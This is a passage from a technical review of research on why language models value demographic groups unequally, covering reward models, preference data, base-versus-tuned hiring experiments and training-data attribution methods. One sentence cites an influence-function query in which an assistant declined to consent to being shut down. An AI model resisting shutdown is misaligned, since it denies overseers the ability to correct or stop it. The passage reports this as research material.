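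It is also unclear whether the annotations caused the low ranks. The comparison of Llama and Gemma showed that reward models inherit some of their values from the language models they start from. Christian and colleagues say that poor documentation of training data makes it hard to attribute a reward model's behaviour to particular development choices.

If preference feedback explained why different companies' models favour the same groups, their reward models should share the relevant leanings. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with American survey respondents. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers to a survey question into a distribution of opinion, then measured how close that distribution was to the answers of 60 demographic groups. The order of the groups by closeness was largely similar across models, with an average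 rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with people in the American South with less formal education.

This agreement could arise even if the reward models don't favor those people's opinions. A reward model whose scores hardly differ between answers produces a nearly flat distribution, which will be closest to whichever groups are most divided. That could also explain why the models were a poor match for groups with more extreme political views. Agreement was weak on the divisions closest to nationality and race, with a rank correlation of 0.30 across ethnic groups and 0.05 for US citizenship, compared with 0.91 across income groups.

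The reward models also differed in the stereotypes they rewarded. One consistently scored stereotyped sentences above their opposites for all groups and another did so for racial groups, while most showed no clear preference. Adding a description of a particular group to the prompt did little to change which opinions any model rewarded. This variation suggests that stereotypes in reward models depend on the individual model and are therefore a poor explanation for a ranking that chat models from several companies share.

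### Preference data about gender minorities

An earlier study, *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), followed one difference between groups through training in 16 Llama and Pythia models, made up of four base models and three tuned versions of each. The models continued sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and an automatic classifier labelled the resulting texts as showing positive, neutral or negative regard. The table gives the share of texts about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people that were negative, minus the same share for texts about men and women in general, in percentage points.

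| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO without SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The same three preference datasets had different effects depending on the starting model. When DPO followed directly on pretraining, the gap narrowed in both Pythia models, stayed about the same in Llama 7B and more than doubled in Llama 13B. When DPO followed SFT, it widened the gap by about 3 points in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B but barely changed it in the other two. In Llama 13B, most of the increase came during SFT. If the feedback were the sole source of the gap, it should have pushed all four models in the same direction.

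Negative regard also differs from a low valuation. Many of the texts that became negative after DPO described hardship or social rejection, such as a person who fears being fired if her bosses find out. A model that associates a group with suffering might well choose to save that group's members first.

Ovalle and colleagues also tried to isolate what DPO had added. They used the reward that DPO implies for each answer, which rises with the ratio of the answer's probability after DPO to its probability before. This ratio shows how much more likely DPO made an answer, whatever its original probability. The researchers took 15,600 pairs of sentences that made stigmatising claims, such as that a group is unfit for professional work. In each pair, one sentence was about a gender-diverse group and the other made the same claim about a comparison group.

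With no bias, the sentence about the gender-diverse group should have the higher implied reward in half of the pairs. It had the higher reward in 51% to 92% of pairs, depending on the model, with the highest figure for Llama 13B after SFT and DPO. Because the ratio removes the starting model's own preference, these figures seem to be good evidence that DPO contributed to the stigma, although all the sentences were stigmatising, so DPO may just have made the models more likely to name gender-diverse people in any sentence. Ruling that out would require a matching set of favourable sentences. The implied rewards also don't match the texts that the models wrote. In Llama 7B, DPO without SFT left the gap in negative texts almost unchanged, yet the stigmatising sentence about the gender-diverse group had the higher implied reward in 83% of pairs.

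The preference data contain some plausible causes. A search for terms such as "transgender" found 1,043 examples in a dataset built from Reddit discussions, 250 in Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 12 in a third. The Reddit examples include arguments over transgender athletes, and some of Anthropic's contain insults meant to teach a model to refuse. Ovalle and colleagues point out that a developer who also uses such data for SFT trains only on the preferred answers, some of which contain harmful bias. In that case, an asymmetry that appears during SFT could still come from the annotators' choices.

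## Whether the asymmetry exists before post-training

If pretraining text is the source, a base model should already favour the same groups as the chat model made from it. If instruction data or preference feedback is the source, the base model should show little asymmetry, or a different one. On the sceptical view, whether the base model shows the asymmetry will depend on the task.

### What a matched pair can identify

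A *matched pair* is a base model and the tuned model made from it, compared on the same questions. The two have the same architecture, size and pretraining text, so none of these can explain a difference between their answers. Let d be the log-odds with which a model picks a member of one group over an otherwise identical member of another. The effect of post-training is

d_tuned − d_base

This difference combines the effects of everything the developer did after pretraining. A difference of 0.10 could come from a gain of 0.10 during SFT alone, or from a gain of 0.15 during SFT and a loss of 0.05 during preference optimisation. In a small Olmo 3 model, for example, safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Separating these effects requires checkpoints saved between stages. *Value Drifts* used such checkpoints to show that stances on policy questions moved mainly during SFT.

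A base model is also not entirely free of other models' post-training, since its pretraining text may contain chatbot conversations.

### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, applied the matched-pair design to job applicants. They tested 20 tuned models and 9 base models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation they generated 100 candidates from public labour-market data, with known education, work experience, grades and skills, and used GPT-4o to help turn these profiles into realistic résumés. They made eight copies of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not disabled. A short block near the top stated these attributes, so the models didn't have to infer them from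 a name.

Each model saw 70,800 pairs of candidates with a job description and answered "1" or "2". The two candidates in a pair always came from different profiles. Because every qualification is a known number, a regression can estimate how much weight a model gives to each one and to each group:

log( P(select i) / P(select j) ) = β_F·ΔF + β_B·ΔB + β_D·ΔD + qualification terms + position term

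ΔF is 1 if only candidate i is a woman, −1 if only candidate j is, and 0 if they have the same sex. ΔB and ΔD are defined the same way for Black and disabled candidates. β_F is the log-odds advantage of a woman over an otherwise identical man.

Across the 20 tuned models, the three weights were 0.119, 0.079 and −0.066. The models therefore selected women 13% more often than identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than identical White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than identical candidates without a disability. The 13% advantage means that a woman gets the job over an otherwise identical man about 53% of the time. The effects are small, but every tuned model favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates. The results for disability differed in direction from model to model.

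Even within this one task, the asymmetry also varied with the rest of the résumé. When résumés included no work experience or accompanying descriptions of skills, the tuned models' advantage for women fell from 15% to 10%, and the penalty for disability rose from 7% to 11%.

Base models showed effects in the same directions, but much smaller ones. Across ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training amplified the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Wang and colleagues conclude that post-training drives the demographic effects.

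The base models slightly favoured Black candidates, whereas a model that had simply learned to imitate employers would penalise them. In a meta-analysis of 169 experiments with fictitious job applications, which the hiring study uses as its human benchmark, real employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses. Pretraining text contains much besides employers' decisions, including arguments against discrimination, descriptions of diversity policies and possibly other chatbots' answers about hiring.

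### Larger group effects or more decisive answers

The 396% increase suggests that post-training created most of the asymmetry, but post-training also made the models respond far more strongly to qualifications. The table gives the weights in the ten matched pairs. The weights for education and experience are per year, those for grades and general skills are per standard deviation, and those for technical skills compare having the skills with not having them.

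| | Base models | Tuned models | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.0255 | 0.1263 | 4.95 |
| Black | 0.0187 | 0.0960 | 5.13 |
| Disabled | −0.0345 | −0.0871 | 2.52 |
| Education | 0.0214 | 0.0967 | 4.52 |
| Work experience | 0.0938 | 0.3994 | 4.26 |
| General skills | 0.0741 | 0.3041 | 4.10 |
| Grades | 0.1422 | 0.4964 | 3.49 |
| Technical skills | 0.0881 | 0.2953 | 3.35 |

The qualification weights rose by 235% to 352%, which means that they became 3.35 to 4.52 times as large. Dividing the growth in a group effect by the growth in a qualification weight shows how much the group effect changed relative to the model's general responsiveness:

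Female: 4.95 / 4.52 = 1.10 to 4.95 / 3.35 = 1.48

Disabled: 2.52 / 4.52 = 0.56 to 2.52 / 3.35 = 0.75

Relative to qualifications, the advantage for women grew by 10% to 48%, and the penalty for disability shrank by 25% to 44%. The advantage for Black candidates grew by 14% to 53%.

The same pattern appears when group membership is converted into years of education. Being a woman had the same effect as 1.2 extra years of education in the base models and 1.3 in the tuned models. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives ranges of 0.8 to 1.8 years for the base models and 1.1 to 1.6 for the tuned models, so the data are compatible with no change. Having a disability had the same effect as 1.6 fewer years of education before post-training and 0.9 fewer years after it.

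General responsiveness matters because a weight in this kind of regression depends on how randomly a model chooses. If a base model answered four out of five questions at random and the rest exactly as its tuned version would, each of its small weights would be about a fifth of the tuned model's. Post-training would seem to make every group effect about five times as large, although it had only stopped the random answering.

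Suppose post-training multiplied every weight by some factor k and also shifted the treatment of each group:

tuned weight = k · base weight + shift

With k between 3.35 and 4.52, the shift is 0.01 to 0.04 for women, 0.01 to 0.03 for Black candidates and 0.03 to 0.07 for disabled candidates. On this reading, post-training shifted all three groups slightly upwards. Disabled candidates still ended up with a larger penalty because the base models already disfavoured them, and more decisive answers magnified that bias.

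This decomposition assumes that group weights would otherwise have grown in step with qualification weights, which need not be true. A company that trains a fair assistant wants it to give more weight to experience and none to race, and by that standard post-training failed. The absolute effect also matters to job applicants. Between two otherwise identical candidates, the matched base models chose the woman 50.6% of the time and the tuned models 53.2%. But the relative figures matter more for finding the source of the asymmetry. They are consistent with pretraining supplying the direction of the asymmetry and much of its size relative to qualifications, and post-training making the models act on it.

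### The difficulty of questioning base models

That account assumes that the base models' answers are meaningful, which they may not be. Qualifications and group membership together explained practically none of the base models' choices (a pseudo R² of −0.003, compared with 0.289 for the tuned models). Wang and colleagues also excluded the base version of Qwen2.5-3B because it needed too many retries to produce valid answers.

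A habit of answering "1" can have the same effect as random answering. If a model picks the first option with probability p whoever the candidates are, swapping the order and averaging shrinks any small preference by a factor of about

4p(1 − p)

With p at 0.95, only 19% of the preference remains, so this habit alone could account for a fivefold difference between a base model and a tuned one. A regression can correct for the habit with a position term, but the regression behind the amplification figures uses a single position term for all the base models. If some base models preferred "1" and others "2", that term would average out to about zero, and its estimate is close to zero. The researchers also ran a separate regression for each model, which allows for individual habits, and the base models' effects were still smaller. Position habits are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

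Reading a base model's probabilities directly is a better way to question it than sampling an answer. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) did this with 11 matched pairs. Its prompts listed five options and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be a letter. In every base model, at least 96.7% of the probability fell on the five letters, so base models can answer in the right format when given a prompt like this.

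However, the base models still spread probability almost evenly across the options. On a scale from 0 (all probability on one option) to 1 (an even spread), they averaged 0.919, while the tuned models averaged 0.274. A nearly even spread can create an asymmetry or hide one, as it may have done in the hiring study.

The task in this study was to rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text is. Occhipinti and colleagues compared each model's predicted ratings with those of real annotators from different groups, using a similarity score:

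s = 1 − EMD / 4

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many steps it moves along the five-point scale. A score of 1 is a perfect match. When given no information about the annotator, the base models matched White annotators better than Black ones by 0.089, and the tuned models by 0.047. Taken at face value, these figures show that post-training roughly halved the racial asymmetry.

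However, much of the base models' gap came from differences in the number of annotators per group. Many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator, so the target distribution for that group put all its probability on a single rating. The ratings of several White annotators usually spread over more of the scale, and a nearly flat prediction is closer to a spread-out target. When the researchers kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, the base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed. The tuned models' racial gaps also shrank but stayed positive in every model.

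Neither study's raw comparison between base and tuned models is therefore reliable on its own. Flat answers probably made the base models look more even-handed in hiring than they are, and in the rating task they made them look more partial to White annotators than they are.

### What the safety data contain

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation of the disability penalty in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open data. They examined the safety portion of its instruction data, 110,295 samples that deal largely with harmful requests and refusals. A language model classified each sample by whether it mentioned sex, race or disability, whether it concerned how people in the group are perceived or treated, and whether it argued for their equal standing. Its labels matched those of human annotators on at least 98% of the samples checked.

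Disability came up in 4.6% of samples, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider in samples about treatment, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. In samples that argued for equality, it appeared 34% and 40% less often, respectively. The researchers suggest that this imbalance is why post-training helped women and Black candidates but not disabled ones.

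They also examined the activations of Olmo-3-32B. They changed one label on the first candidate, for example from "male" to "female", and measured how far this pushed the network towards selecting that candidate. At the final layer, post-training increased the push by 0.267 for women and 0.440 for Black candidates, and lowered it by 0.083 for disabled candidates. These changes agree with the models' choices, but the measurements can't show which training data caused them.

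The audit covers about 5% of the 2.15 million instruction samples and none of the preference data. This gap is serious because the matched pairs can't show whether the effect came from SFT. Homework answers and career advice in the other 95% could matter more than refusals, especially since fine-tuning can pass on opinions through examples that never mention those opinions.

The frequencies also match the behaviour only partly. The figures imply that the safety data contain more text about the treatment of Black people, and more arguments for their equality, than they do for women. If such samples produced the advantage, it should be larger for Black candidates. The internal measurements in Olmo-3-32B do show that order, but across the tuned models women had the larger advantage. A shortage of favourable text would also explain why disabled candidates gained little, but not why their penalty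 grew. The growth in general responsiveness explains the larger penalty without relying on the safety data.

### Whether tuning changes the order of groups

If post-training mostly makes a model act more firmly on existing associations, the order of groups should be similar before and after it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found roughly this in the internal activations of three small models, two Gemma 2 and one Llama 3.

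They built a measure of how expert a model takes its user to be. They fed the model sentences in which the speaker is an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and sentences in which the speaker is a beginner. Subtracting the average activations for the beginners from those for the experts gave a direction in the network's activations. They then asked work-related questions followed by a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer", and measured how far the activations pointed in the expert direction. Pushing the activations along this direction generally made the answers harder to read and raised the share of candidates the models would hire, so the measure captures something that can affect behaviour.

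The expertise scores differed between groups in both the base and the tuned models. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but left the order of groups largely unchanged, with exceptions such as a lower score for White users in the tuned Gemma-2-9B. It also introduced a consistent income gap in the complexity of answers, which the base models had not shown.

The order varied between models. The tuned Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Each model's order largely survived tuning, but the models did not share a common ranking, whereas chat models from different companies did when valuing lives.

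Similarly, in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), the activations of all seven base models distinguished language about each of the five moral foundations tested. These foundations are categories psychologists use for moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. Post-training strengthened some of the distinctions and weakened others, depending on the model family. As with expertise, a distinction in the activations doesn't have to influence what a model chooses. The policy stances that Ceron and colleagues measured in the Olmo 3 base model are more direct evidence that a leaning can show in answers before any post-training.

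Fuentes and Mueller also ran a hiring test on the tuned models and found no significant differences by race or sex, which seems to contradict the larger hiring study. Their test was much smaller, with 111 résumés for an IT job, and used names to suggest each candidate's race and sex. Gemma-2-9B would have hired 78.4% of the Black women, with a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points. Raising the odds of being hired by 13%, the advantage for women in the larger study, would increase that rate by about 2 points, which a test of this size could easily miss.

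The difference in tasks could also change the result. In the smaller test, the model decided whether to hire one person, while in the larger one it chose between two people whose race, sex and disability were stated outright. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that a large imbalance between men and women in Llama-3.1-70B disappeared when the model judged one person at a time.

### An asymmetry that appears after tuning

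*LLM-as-a-Demographic* reaches a conclusion closer to that of the hiring study. In the main part of the experiment, the prompt told the model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as a Black annotator. This brought base models' predicted ratings closer to the real ratings of every group tested. With tuned models, it improved the match for White people and men but worsened it for Asian people, women and, most of all, Black people. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore identify instruction tuning as a possible source of the asymmetry.

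Accuracy and direction are different things, however. The study also reports how far each profile moved the models' average rating of offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the real group's ratings were from the overall human average:

| Profile | Real difference | Shift in base models | Shift in tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |
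| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 |
| Woman | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |

The order of the profiles in the offensiveness ratings is the same in the base and tuned models. The base models already rated comments as more offensive when answering as a woman than as a man, and the tuned models did too, although real men and women hardly differed. This gap more than doubled after post-training, from 0.018 to 0.043. The gap between the Black and White profiles grew from 0.075 to 0.106, while the difference between real Black and White people was 0.070. The order of the profiles changed somewhat more in the ratings of politeness and intimacy.

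The asymmetry in accuracy arose largely because adding a profile mostly lowered base models' ratings and mostly raised tuned models' ratings. Without a profile, base models rated comments as more offensive than people did, so lower ratings brought them closer to the human ones. The tuned models' higher ratings took them further away. Which groups gained or lost accuracy also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt presented the profile as the annotator's own words in an interview, tuned models became less accurate for all 16 groups, while base models still improved for all of them.

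This study measures how well a model imitates annotators, so it gives little evidence of whose interests the model favours. A model that exaggerates how offended Black people are could either protect them more or dismiss their complaints. Still, for the expertise scores, the hiring weights and these ratings, at least part of the ranking of groups was present in the base model, and post-training changed how strongly it showed and added some new differences.

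### Exchange rates before post-training

No published study appears to have measured exchange rates between lives in base models or at checkpoints during training. Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models for most of their main experiments.

The measurement looks feasible. A researcher could end the forced-choice question with text such as "Answer: (" and record the probabilities of "A" and "B" with the options in both orders, to correct for any position bias. Repeating this with different numbers of lives would give the slope and intercept for each country.

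An exchange rate has an advantage over raw choice probabilities here, because general responsiveness cancels out of it. If post-training multiplies every utility by k, and both countries have the same slope a, the rate stays the same:

e^(k(b_X − b_Y) / (k·a)) = e^((b_X − b_Y) / a)

A tuned model could therefore choose Nigerians over Americans much more often than its base model does and still have the same exchange rate. But if the base model's answers are nearly flat, its slope would be close to zero and its exchange rate very uncertain. The rate should be reported with error margins, and the comparison should exclude any base model that doesn't reliably prefer saving ten people to saving one.

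Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a network's activations, to predict the utilities a model assigns to outcomes. The probes did little better than chance in a 1-billion-parameter model, but in the largest model they were almost as accurate as utilities fitted directly to its choices. To look for the asymmetry before post-training, a researcher could train a probe on a base model's activations to predict the utilities of its tuned version, then test it on countries left out of the probe's training. Success would show that the base model already contained the information needed to reproduce the ranking, but not that it preferred anyone, since the probe might only be detecting how poor each country is.

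Olmo 3 is well suited to both methods because its public checkpoints would also show whether any change came during SFT or during preference optimisation. Wang and colleagues included two sizes of Olmo 3 in their hiring study but compared only the base and final versions. Repeating their test on the intermediate checkpoints could show how much of the post-training effect came from each stage.

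## Whether data attribution can name the responsible examples

Comparing checkpoints can show which stage of training an asymmetry appears in, but a stage may contain billions of documents. Data attribution methods score each training example by how much it contributed to a behaviour. If the scores were reliable, a researcher could read the highest-scoring examples and see whether they were web pages, example answers or preference pairs.

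Some tools, such as OLMoTrace, only look for passages of a model's output that also occur in its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a short story that a model wrote in Chinese. A line about a little princess with a pet fox matched the pretraining corpus, and one about a girl who reads about technology and psychology matched the instruction data. The review calls these samples influential, but a match shows only that the same words occur in both places. When a model is forced to choose between lives, its output is a single letter, which is too short for a match to be informative.

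### How an influence function works

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if training had given one example slightly more weight. The behaviour, f, has to change smoothly with the model's parameters. A count of how often the model saves group X won't do, because it stays constant under small changes and then jumps when an answer flips. The log-odds are smooth:

f = average over prompts of log( P(save X) / P(save Y) )

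Half of the prompts should list X first, to cancel any tendency to answer "A". Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed a smooth measure for the same reason when they traced a small model's grammar to its training sentences in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, so they compared the log-probabilities of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one instead of counting correct answers.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique into machine learning from robust statistics. Suppose training minimises the average loss over n examples, and we add ε times the loss L(z) of one example z. The best parameters shift, and f shifts with them. At ε = 0, the rate at which f changes is

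I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z changes as each parameter increases. Training on z moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The gradient ∇f describes how the preference responds to each parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in directions where the loss curves steeply and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. A score is therefore large when z moves parameters that the preference depends on and that the other examples constrain only weakly.

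With this sign convention, a positive score means that more weight on z would strengthen the preference for X. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it changes f by about −I(z)/n. Koh and Liang take f to be the loss on a test answer, so a positive score marks an example that makes the answer less likely. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score marks an example that supports the prediction. Anyone who confuses the two conventions will attribute the asymmetry to texts that counteracted it.

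A model with a single parameter θ shows how the numbers work. Let θ be the log-odds of saving X over Y, so that ∇f is 1, and let the training data be ten examples, six that save X and four that save Y. The loss is lowest when the model saves X 60% of the time, which puts θ at ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The curvature there is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The gradient is −0.4 for an example that saves X and 0.6 for one that saves Y:

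I(example that saves X) = −1 × (1/0.24) × (−0.4) = 1.67

I(example that saves Y) = −1 × (1/0.24) × 0.6 = −2.5

Removing one example that saves X should therefore lower θ by 0.167. Retraining on the other nine gives ln(5/4), or 0.223, so the true drop is 0.182. Removing one that saves Y should raise θ by 0.25, and the true rise is 0.288. The approximation is reasonably close even with only ten examples.

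Koh and Liang found that influence functions closely predicted the effect of removing single training images from a simple classifier of handwritten digits and retraining it. But influence functions are derived by assuming that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) warn that influence functions poorly predict the results of retraining neural networks. The scores better describe how the finished model would respond to a small change in the weight of a training example, and Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss large reorganisations during training. If a model acquired its valuation of groups through such a reorganisation, the scores might not identify the texts that triggered it.

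### What scale forces

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and estimates its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. Methods of this kind also add a constant, the damping, to the curvature in every direction. Without damping, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 would multiply part of the score by 1,000. A damping of 0.1 reduces that factor to about 10. These approximations let the group study models of up to 52 billion parameters.

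The gradients are also too large to keep. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports that one training example's gradient takes 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. Storing the gradients of 3.8 million instruction examples, the number in the largest such experiment so far, would take about 61 petabytes. Researchers therefore project each gradient onto far fewer directions and compress the result. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety to training data, stores two lists of 32 numbers per layer, whose products approximate a grid of 1,024 numbers. Heo and colleagues keep little more than the sign of each projected number. Their method still gave competitive results with less than 16 kilobytes per example, about a millionth of the size of the 8-billion-parameter model's full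 gradient.

The third way to reduce computation is to score only some of the documents. Grosse and colleagues searched a fraction of the pretraining corpus, partly by preselecting sequences that shared distinctive words with the query. With larger models, this risks missing influential sequences that share the query's themes but not its words. In one query, an assistant declined to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave, and another about a man close to death in a desert. If a large model's concern for Nigerians came from stories about poor or endangered people in general, a search for documents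 that mention Nigeria would miss them.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) on which they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model, without preselecting candidates. Their method, TrackStar, reduces each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects it for curvature and scales it to length 1. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, so at the same rate a corpus of 5 trillion tokens would need about 2.7 petabytes.

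The researchers tested the method on facts, such as which country a college is in. They took one more training step on a passage that TrackStar had ranked in the top ten and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. It rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for passages found by BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact. The influential passages often mentioned only one of the names involved, or made a particular answer more likely in general. When the question was where the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated, the top passage was about a baroque orchestra in Amsterdam. The texts behind a valuation of groups may be just as indirect, and a researcher reading them might not see why they matter.

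The largest experiment on instruction data is in *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), which scored 3.8 million examples for a 70-billion-parameter model and could reuse the stored gradients for new queries. *STRIDE* (2026) used smaller models but tested its method more strictly. For each model size, it used 256 subsets of the pretraining data to measure how the outputs depend on which documents are present. Attribution methods predict these effects by adding up the scores of the documents in each subset, and the benchmark is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects. An existing method, RDS, reached a correlation of only about 0.07 at every model size. *STRIDE*'s own method did better than all the earlier ones.

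| Study | Largest model | Data searched | Check on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | Part of the pretraining corpus | Simulated nudge to a trained model |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | All 160 billion pretraining tokens | One extra training step |
| Li and colleagues | 70 billion | 3.8 million instruction examples | One extra training step; retraining only for GPT-2 |
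| Heo and colleagues | 32 billion | Instruction data of OLMo 2 | Agreement with uncompressed scores; retraining only for GPT-2 |
| *STRIDE* | 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion pretraining tokens | 256 data subsets |

Checks on attribution methods become weaker as models grow. For the largest models, researchers compare an approximation with a less compressed one, or with the effect of one extra training step on a finished model. Neither comparison shows how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without the data.

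### Training on the output instead

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reverses the procedure by training the model on one of its own outputs and observing which training examples this affects. Its method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model. It uses ten steps of gradient descent to make the output more likely in one copy and ten steps of gradient ascent to make it less likely in the other. An approximate curvature correction protects the rest of what the model has learned. DABGO then computes the loss of every training example under both copies and ranks the examples by the absolute difference between the two losses.

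For valuations of groups, one copy could be pushed towards saving X and the other towards saving Y, using the log-odds f from before. If the step size η is small, a first-order approximation gives

L(z) in the Y copy − L(z) in the X copy ≈ 2η · I(z)

DABGO is close to an influence function with a simpler curvature correction. An example supports saving X if it is easier to predict for the copy of the model that favours X. The published version takes the absolute value, so it can't distinguish examples that support saving X from those that oppose it. A researcher studying valuations would have to keep the sign.

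The method doesn't require computing a gradient for each training example, and it can score a sentence, a document or a whole dataset. But each new behaviour requires another pass through the data, whereas stored gradients can be reused for many queries. By the usual estimate, computing the loss on a text takes about a third of the compute of training on it, so running both copies over a corpus takes about two thirds of the compute of training on it once. A random sample from each source would take far less compute and would be enough for comparing averages.

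Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on 2 million tokens of literature. For the Wikipedia model, one training step on DABGO's ten top-ranked examples changed the probability of an output by 78% on average. The change was 57% for BM25's examples and about 9% for both TrackStar's examples and random ones. For four outputs of the literature model, they also removed the top 20, 50 or 100 examples and retrained from scratch. Removing DABGO's examples raised the loss on those outputs the most.

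TrackStar did no better than chance in the test by Berdoz and colleagues, although it had clearly beaten BM25 in the test by Chang and colleagues. Berdoz and colleagues left out one of TrackStar's corrections, traced whole generated sentences instead of short factual answers, and counted a fall in probability as much as a rise. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, which shows that a good result on one task is only weak evidence of how well a method will do on another.

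### Repetition and answer format

In most tests of data attribution, nobody knows which documents were responsible for a model's output. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, solved this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Only the documents that state an invented fact can have taught it to the model, so a perfect attribution method would rank them first.

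Attribution methods recovered a much smaller share of the responsible documents when many documents stated the same fact. The gradient method TRAK recovered about 90% when each of 50 facts appeared in only one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's rate to almost zero. These tests used a few thousand documents, whereas an attitude towards a nationality, if it comes from pretraining, is probably spread over millions.

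Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods combine the tokens in a document. Only a few tokens carry the evidence, so averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The usual loss makes this worse, because its gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A token the model predicts with 99% probability keeps only a hundredth of its weight, even if it states the fact in question. Removing this factor and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. It is less clear that these changes would help with valuations, because sympathy for a group may come from the tone of a whole article, while a fact about a function has an obvious critical token.

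The format of the question can also distort attribution. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of letters, and structured data. Gradients from different benchmarks had a corrected similarity of about 0.4 when the answer format matched, while gradients from the same questions in different formats had a similarity of about zero. When a well-known method selected training examples for a multiple-choice test, it picked examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool.

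For a query that asks whose life to save and accepts only "A" or "B", attribution could therefore rank multiple-choice chemistry quizzes highly. Those quizzes might affect the answer by teaching the model to reply with a letter, but they don't explain which group it favours. Using the difference in log-odds over both orders of the options should remove part of this effect, although Kim and colleagues did not test this. Asking the same question in free text would also help, since an example that ranks high in both versions is less likely to do so because of the format.

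To correct for this problem, TrackStar gives less weight to whatever the gradients of all the test questions have in common. If every question in the set compares Nigerians with Americans, the preference itself is part of what they have in common, and the correction could remove it. The set should therefore also include A-or-B questions about cars, money and other subjects.

### Disagreement between methods

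*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 attribution methods. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity according to a separate embedding model, and overlapping words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets, which gave 35 models, and had every method score 1,000 random training documents for each model.

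Methods that used different kinds of information mostly agreed poorly with each other, almost regardless of the base model. The choice of method would therefore largely determine which documents a researcher blames for an asymmetry. Reading the documents suggested some reasons for the disagreement. Keyword methods responded to instructions and persona descriptions that recur throughout the data. Methods based on gradients or internal states sometimes grouped refusals of harmful requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the two have no subject in common.

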